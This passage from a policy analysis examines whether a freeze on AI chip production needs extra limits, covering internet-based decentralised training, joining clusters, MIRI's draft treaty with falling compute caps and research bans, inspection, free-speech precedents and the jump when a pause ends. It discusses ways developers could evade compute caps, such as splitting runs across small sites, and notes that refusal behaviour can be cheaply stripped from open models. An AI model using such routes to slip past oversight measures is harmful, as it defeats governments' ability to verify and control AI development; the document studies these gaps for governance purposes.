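| Llama 2 7B | Data centre | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7% |
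| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B matched Meta's Llama 2 70B on this test of general knowledge with a bit more than half the computation. The comparison favors internet training, because Llama 2 came out in 2023 and Covenant's developers had better text to train on. Covenant-72B scored about four points lower than Llama 2 on two of the other tests. The other two internet runs had poor results. Consilience, from Nous Research, did no better than guessing on MMLU, where each question has four possible answers.

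Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant's contributors computed for 20 minutes per round and spent 70 seconds on everything else. They give the utilisation as 94.5%, which is the share of time spent computing and is higher than the share of the chips' rated speed would be. They assume download speeds of 500 megabits per second and upload speeds of 110, which seem inconsistent with the 70 seconds. Based on their description of the compression, each update should be about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. If the speeds are right, contributors would have spent less than 70% of the time computing. The paper may have meant megabytes, which would make the connections eight times faster and the 70 seconds plausible, but then these were not ordinary home connections.

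Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which a machine can do with a version of the model that is a few training steps out of date. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to help train an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way. The machines generating attempts used four times as much computation as those updating the model. However, the company went back to a central cluster for the larger INTELLECT-3.

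### The gap to frontier runs

xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI considered the largest training run when it wrote about power, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Grok 4 is from mid-2025, so if the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, the gap is now closer to 10,000.

Epoch AI finds that the computation used in internet training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If that continued while frontier runs grew fivefold a year, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report came out 15 months earlier, so growth between the two was a little over fivefold a year. At that rate, internet runs would barely gain on the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but much of the 20-fold growth came from starting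 with very small runs.

Bandwidth probably won't keep projects like INTELLECT-1 from reaching frontier size. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available ways to reduce communication, infrequent exchanges and 8-bit updates, and Epoch AI thinks combining more of them would allow frontier-size runs. But it doubts that these projects can gather enough chips. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, reached a peak speed that would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a respectable model by the standards of 2023 or 2024. A network with as much money invested in equipment as Bitcoin, around $30 billion, could provide 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

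Epoch AI concludes that projects that train models over the internet could use 50 to 5,000 times more computation than they do today, and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. But if their computation grew 20-fold a year, they would reach even the 5,000-fold increase in less than three years.

A freeze would help these projects catch up, because the frontier would stop moving once the leaders had used up their spare capacity. Closing a 1,000-fold gap would take 2.3 years at 20-fold annual growth, or about four years at the recent rate. But a freeze would also make chips harder to get. Every chip added to an internet run would have to come from some other use, and owners could probably earn more by renting scarce chips to companies.

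### How much a freeze would leave to gain

Joining clusters lets one training run use more of the world's existing chips. The largest possible gain is the number of chips in the run divided by the number at the largest single site. At the end of 2025, the largest site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, under 2% of the world's total.

The last column of the table is based on sites of that size and on Epoch AI's estimate that training needs 1.5 times as much computation for every eightfold increase in the number of copies. Dedicated fibre could make the losses much smaller.

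| Chips in one run | H100-equivalents | Gain over the largest site | Gain after low-communication losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's | 1.74 million | 5.8× | 4.1× |
| Those of the five largest developers | 6.1 million | 20× | 11× |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 67× | 29× |

The estimate of OpenAI's tenfold to twentyfold reserve was already based on the assumption that its chips could work together, so these gains don't add to it. The gains also shrink as owners move chips into larger buildings. Joining sites would matter more under a law like the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, which would stop American companies from constructing those larger buildings.

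Ownership is the tightest limit. OpenAI can connect its own sites, but reaching the second row would require five competitors to share a model, or governments to force them to. The last row is a theoretical maximum, since many of the chips belong to firms that need them for something else. At 25% of their rated speed, all 20 million chips could supply 8.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. Moving data between chips could become a serious obstacle sooner, starting at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, although larger batches of text might overcome it. The 23-site design exceeds that limit by using batches 17 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's.

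Part of the ownership problem would be solved if chips could join training for a few hours at a time. Demand for AI services falls at night, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated this by adding and removing groups of chips during training. When the number of groups peaked at four times the usual level, their method finished in 62% of the normal time with no drop in quality, compared with 80% for ordinary data parallelism. A laboratory with a fixed chip stock could use this method to train on its inference chips during quiet hours and still serve customers during the day.

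The same experiments suggest that mixing old and new chips would be manageable. In a run that combined two generations of Google's chips, waiting for every group of chips before merging their updates kept the chips busy 84% of the time. Merging updates as they arrived raised that to 100%, with similar test scores. This would be valuable in a freeze, when owners could not replace slow chips. But the model had only 2 billion parameters, and combining Google's chips with Nvidia's or Huawei's would take more engineering.

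In DiLoCo, every site needs enough memory for a full copy of the model, which excludes many smaller owners. At Wojdyla's figure of 16 bytes per parameter, a Covenant contributor's eight B200s can hold just under 100 billion parameters, with no memory left for anything else. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would need about 130 B200s at every site. Splitting the model between sites removes the need for a full copy at each one, and Pluralis Research has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way by compressing the data sent between sites up to 100-fold. Larger models suit this approach better because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation.

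Developers trying to catch up can join clusters instead of waiting years for better methods. Without losses, 23 clusters of 1,000 H100s could train the 10²⁶ FLOP model from the earlier examples in 100 days. With losses at Epoch AI's rate, it would take about 50 clusters, if that rate holds so far beyond the eight copies in the data. Those clusters would be unavailable for anything else during the run, and somebody would have to bring 50 owners together.

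Training across clusters also weakens rules that depend on the size of a single site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that large data centres have appealed to regulators because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. It distinguishes big companies that train across several of their own sites from communities that train over the internet. The companies remain few and visible, but the communities could eventually include many owners who each fall below any limit on site size. Scher and Thiergart therefore favour tracking the chips themselves over looking for data centres, since many sites can increasingly act as one.

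## Whether a chip freeze needs limits on research beside it

Under a chip freeze, AI developers could still find methods that need less computation and put more of their existing chips into one training run. To close these gaps, governments could restrict research, restrict the chips people already own, or cap the size of training runs and keep lowering the cap as methods improved.

| Supplement to a freeze | Growth it would stop | What governments must check | Main costs |
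|---|---|---|---|
| Research limits | Better methods | What researchers and AI systems work on | Lost knowledge, surveillance of researchers, conflict with free speech |
| Limits on existing chips | Larger runs on joined or reassigned chips | Where chips are and what they compute | Inspectors in private data centres, lost services if chips go dark |
| A falling cap on training | More capable new models | The size of every run, at smaller and smaller sites | More and more ordinary computing comes under control |

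The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a detailed plan that combines all three. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. Factories could keep making AI chips unless inspectors were unable to track them. The treaty relies on controlling what chips do and what researchers study, rather than on pausing fabrication.

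### MIRI's rules for training and chips

The draft bans training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. It sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement. Governments can't recall open models that people have already downloaded, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them much.

For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must submit their code, data and plans in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list. Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

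The chip rules are meant to make these caps enforceable. Within 120 days, countries must move every group of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At half their rated eight-bit speed, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the work operators reported. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Otherwise, companies could keep serving existing models.

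Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and hurt financial markets. They chose to monitor chips rather than destroy them, which is what Krueger proposes, because they want people to keep the benefits of current AI. Monitoring would give a shorter warning, because a country that broke the agreement would already have the chips it needed, while rebuilding a dismantled chip industry could take a decade or more.

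### A cap that has to keep falling

A fixed cap gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. To keep preventing the same capabilities, governments would have to lower both the training cap and the limit on unmonitored chips at that rate.

| Efficiency growth per year | Time until the cap falls from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | Time until the unmonitored limit falls from 16 H100s to one |
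|---|---|---|
| 1.12× | 41 years | 24 years |
| 1.4× | 14 years | 8 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10× | 2 years | 1.2 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 8 months |

If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a single H100 would reach the limit in two and a half years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if possible. The draft's threefold rate may also be too low, since MIRI published a 60-fold estimate a month later.

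The draft does not lower the cap automatically. The head of the agreement's technical body can lower it immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country could therefore block a lasting reduction while methods improved.

### Controlling hardware and nothing else

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes falling caps on compute, with no limits on research. Its "Compute Pause Button" combines chip registries, export and production controls, identity checks on cloud customers, and chips that stop working after a set amount of computation unless an authority renews their licence. Firmware licensing for existing chips could be ready within a year, but skilled attackers might defeat it. Tamper-resistant hardware would take several years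 to develop.

An expert panel would lower the cap when a model reached a given score on broad tests with less computation than earlier models had needed. The panel could do this only if somebody trained the more efficient model and disclosed it. Developers could split a large run into pieces that each stayed under the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider limiting the links between chips to prevent this, but they expect the limits to become less effective as decentralised training improves.

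Knaan Harpaz also favors controls on hardware alone, because he thinks governments can't contain ideas or verify limits on software. In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, he dismisses small-scale cheating on the grounds that frontier training requires clusters of more than 50,000 chips.

Hardware controls alone might work for about five years if the freeze slows research as much as in the milder case from the research model above, and for less time if it doesn't. In that case, efficiency rises 14-fold over five years, so a run that needs 50,000 chips today would need about 3,600. If efficiency instead kept tripling every year, the run would need about 200. Scher and colleagues think governments could find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents fairly easily, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

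### What the research ban covers

MIRI's draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI, or dramatically cut the computation needed to develop it
- decentralised training that would allow development outside monitored sites, and methods designed to evade the caps
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

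The commentary on the draft also lists better algorithms for inference as prohibited research. Under the draft, countries must not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it doesn't advance general capabilities.

A research division with a representative from each member country would decide which restricted work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. The United States and China could each veto its changes.

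Scher and colleagues think falling compute caps can't be enough on their own because algorithmic progress is uneven. They cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the Transformer cut the required computation 7.2-fold, a gain that would ordinarily take about two years. Another such advance could make dangerous training possible before governments had time to lower the cap. An approach to AI that needed few chips from the start could bypass the chip rules.

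A ban could slow research even if some people ignored it. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that most scientists would obey the law and that the rest would have to work without funding or respectable colleagues. It cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid certain genetic experiments, as evidence that scientists can restrain themselves. But AI researchers currently earn money and prestige for advancing capabilities, so the essay says legal limits would probably be necessary too.

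Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that research effort would fall to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress rises with the square root of effort, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to 1.4-fold at 10% of the old effort and 1.12-fold at 1%. Governments would then have 8 or 24 years, respectively, before the unmonitored limit fell to one H100, instead of two and a half (see the table of falling limits).

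Research limits could therefore make a falling cap workable for much longer. But they affect only new discoveries, so developers could still catch up by using published methods and learning from open models. A secret government project might also continue its research at full strength.

### Checking what researchers do

Scher and colleagues believe research limits are enforceable partly because few people have the skills to advance the frontier. They claim that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute, based on company staffing and conference attendance. Six companies' lists of contributors to leading models contain about 2,700 names. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Major AI conferences attract about 70,000 people.

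The claim is plausible for people who can contribute now, but their number could grow. Tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and leading laboratories are hiring fast.

American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, and the researchers' home governments could supervise. The agreement would also require tracking where these researchers worked and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The United States took a friendlier approach after the Soviet Union collapsed, when it helped fund peaceful jobs for weapons scientists so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere.

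Whistleblowers would get anonymous reporting channels, protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families. Confidentiality agreements couldn't be used against them. The draft doesn't offer payment, because governments might see it as bribing citizens to betray their country. Scher is more open to paying them. He points to the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

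These measures would work best at known companies. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including AI tools that scan a company's code for restricted research. As a precedent for resident auditors, he cites the American nuclear regulator, which has kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. A company like OpenAI would find it hard to hide a large research programme from auditors in its offices.

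Small secret projects are much harder to find. Eight H100s are enough for many experiments, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. MIRI's draft would let people keep up to 16 without monitoring, so its limit on chips can't replace checks on people. Still, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group trying to advance the frontier would probably need more chips eventually, which would make it easier to detect.

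MIRI's draft has a weakness in the most serious case, a secret government project, because surprise inspections require the consent of every member of the agreement's executive council. The council would start with only the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections, gives countries no right to refuse one, although no country has ever requested such an inspection. The draft partly compensates by letting the two powers run their own intelligence operations.

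Monitoring also has to find violations early enough for other countries to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which compute keeps growing. The more compute a cheating country has, the sooner its secret work reaches the frozen frontier, and the less time its rival has to react. In one example, cooperation holds for only 18.9 months. A chip freeze would slow this loss of reaction time, but better methods would continue it by raising effective compute.

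This monitoring could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development is the greater danger, because it could leave a handful of people in charge of superintelligence. They propose narrow powers, international oversight and public reporting as safeguards. These safeguards would matter most where researchers can't challenge surveillance in court.

### Free speech and the atomic precedent

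In the United States, a research ban would face a serious constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably also protects commercial research, though perhaps less strongly. Classifying research to prevent its release would be a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before anyone hears it. Courts presume such restrictions are unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

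A paper that made training 20% cheaper would probably fail that test, even if many such papers together made the chip limits useless. MIRI's draft agreement forbids publishing or teaching prohibited research, so American courts might strike down some of the US commitments while China's stayed in force.

Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI models would have a better chance because it would give developers procedural protections, but Congress would need to pass a law to create one. Governments could also focus limits on large experiments and research funding and leave most papers alone. This would reduce the conflict with free speech, but small experiments would continue and their results would spread.

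The closest American precedent for secret research is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which is still in force. It made information about making atomic weapons, producing nuclear fuel and using that fuel for power secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. This "born secret" rule also applies to information private researchers discover on their own. Violators face fines and prison. Congress loosened the system in 1954 so that companies could learn enough to build civilian reactors.

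The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule violates the First Amendment. In 1979, the government went to court when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The Supreme Court might eventually have decided the question in that case, but the government dropped it as moot.

Secrecy can matter even when rivals know the basic science. Before the United States entered the Second World War, physicists working there withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. In AI, secrecy would work only if many competing laboratories that could run the same experiment failed to find the withheld result.

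The analogy also fails because a bomb needs rare material and large industrial plants, while a useful AI experiment may need only eight chips, and many AI methods are already public. The Atomic Energy Act mainly controls information, whereas MIRI wants to stop the research itself. Secrecy alone would let OpenAI keep finding better methods and using them on its own chips.

### The cryptography precedent

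Export controls on encryption came closer to regulating software research. Until 1996, the US government treated encryption as a military item and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, who had developed an encryption algorithm called Snuffle as an academic project, challenged the rules, arguing that they stopped him from teaching the algorithm, presenting it at conferences or publishing it.

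A federal district court agreed that Bernstein's software was protected speech. On appeal, according to Mark and Scher, the Ninth Circuit distinguished the software from object code, the form of a program that instructs a machine and doesn't communicate ideas to people. The dispute ended before the Supreme Court could consider it, so *Bernstein* isn't binding precedent. But it suggests that a researcher who wanted to publish a training algorithm would have a stronger case than a company that wanted to release a model's parameters.

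Anyone with an ordinary computer can use encryption, but training a leading AI model still takes thousands of specialised chips, so governments can use chip controls to back up a research ban. Each gain in algorithmic efficiency narrows this difference by reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given capability. If people could train dangerous models on home computers, a research ban would have to rely almost entirely on law and persuasion.

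*Why a research ban?*, also on the book's website, gives this as the reason to act early but concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking.

### Vague boundaries and safety research

It's hard to write a rule that separates dangerous AI research from the rest. MIRI's draft restricts work that would "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to develop general-purpose AI, but its commentary calls for a ban on all research that might make AI more efficient to train.

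The difference would be large in practice because many improvements, like most of the later NanoGPT speedrun records, are small but add up. Under the broader rule, someone who found a faster way to train a medical model might commit an offence because the same method worked on language models.

MIRI's list of approved methods partly solves this problem. Developers who plan a run above 10²² FLOP don't have to guess whether a method is dangerous, because they may use only what is on the list. Researchers could also ask the research division for a ruling. But the list doesn't apply to smaller runs, which are enough to develop many new methods. In later work on verification, Scher deliberately leaves open which research to ban.

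The ban could also harm research that makes AI safer. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the training cap, and other safety work could continue as monitored research. Knaan Harpaz argues that existing chips are enough for years of research on understanding and controlling models.

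Researchers still couldn't study problems that appear only in more capable models. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they don't think anyone can yet build such models safely.

Joint safety research might strengthen an agreement. In Gan's example, verified safety research by both countries extends cooperation from 18.9 to 25.5 months, and halving the monitoring cost extends it to 31.8 months. These figures depend on one example's assumptions, but they suggest that governments shouldn't treat safety research only as a loophole.

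### When AI does the research

Interviews and job records are much less useful if AI systems do the research. MIRI's draft assumes that the AI of August 2025 couldn't contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on detecting new training. That assumption is quickly going out of date as laboratories automate their research. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

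Scher thinks automation would make verification harder in some ways and easier in others. Anyone who has an automated researcher's files can copy it, and a small one could run on consumer hardware. But governments can monitor AI systems much more closely than they can monitor people, without raising the same legal and moral objections. Inspectors could scan models' output for restricted research, or configure chips to run only approved models.

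Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for then-current models, given a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Refusals wouldn't help with open models outside monitored sites, because anyone running those models can cheaply remove them.

The timing of a freeze affects how much regulation it needs. If it starts while people still lead the research, governments can watch laboratories and a fairly small group of experts. If it starts after AI can do most of the research, governments also have to control what existing models do on existing chips. Scher and colleagues warn that this would require more invasive measures, which is one reason they want AI development to stop before such systems exist.

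### The jump when a pause ends

Improvements could pile up during a pause and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ends. The size of that jump depends on what the pause restricts.

Developers could use most efficiency gains immediately on existing chips during a halt in chip production, but methods that work only in larger runs and better chip designs would have to wait. If designers kept raising speed per chip 1.35-fold a year, the rate assumed in *AI 2027*'s compute forecast, the first chips made after a five-year halt could be 4.5 times as fast as the last ones made before it. MIRI's proposed ban on chip-design research would reduce that increase. Even without the ban, factories would need time to produce the new chips.

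Lifting a training cap could cause a much larger jump in capability than lifting a chip freeze. Suppose governments capped every training run at 10²⁴ FLOP for five years and then removed the cap overnight. A laboratory with enough chips for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, could immediately use 500 times as much computation, along with five years of better methods. Research limits would reduce the improvement in methods, but not the 500-fold increase in computation.

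Lifting the restrictions in steps, as Knaan Harpaz suggests, would spread out the jump. If governments raised the training cap threefold each year, the laboratory would need almost six years to reach the full 500-fold increase. After a halt in chip production, governments could allow a small number of new chips each year. If methods improved 1.4-fold a year and the chip stock grew by 10%, effective compute would rise about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 7.8-fold before the freeze at the illustrative rates used earlier.

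A gradual release would need the same monitoring and cooperation as the pause itself, since a country that moved faster than agreed could gain a large lead. Governments would also control only the growth that comes from chips. In this example, effective compute would still rise 1.4-fold a year if they released no new chips, and slowing that growth further would require limits on research.
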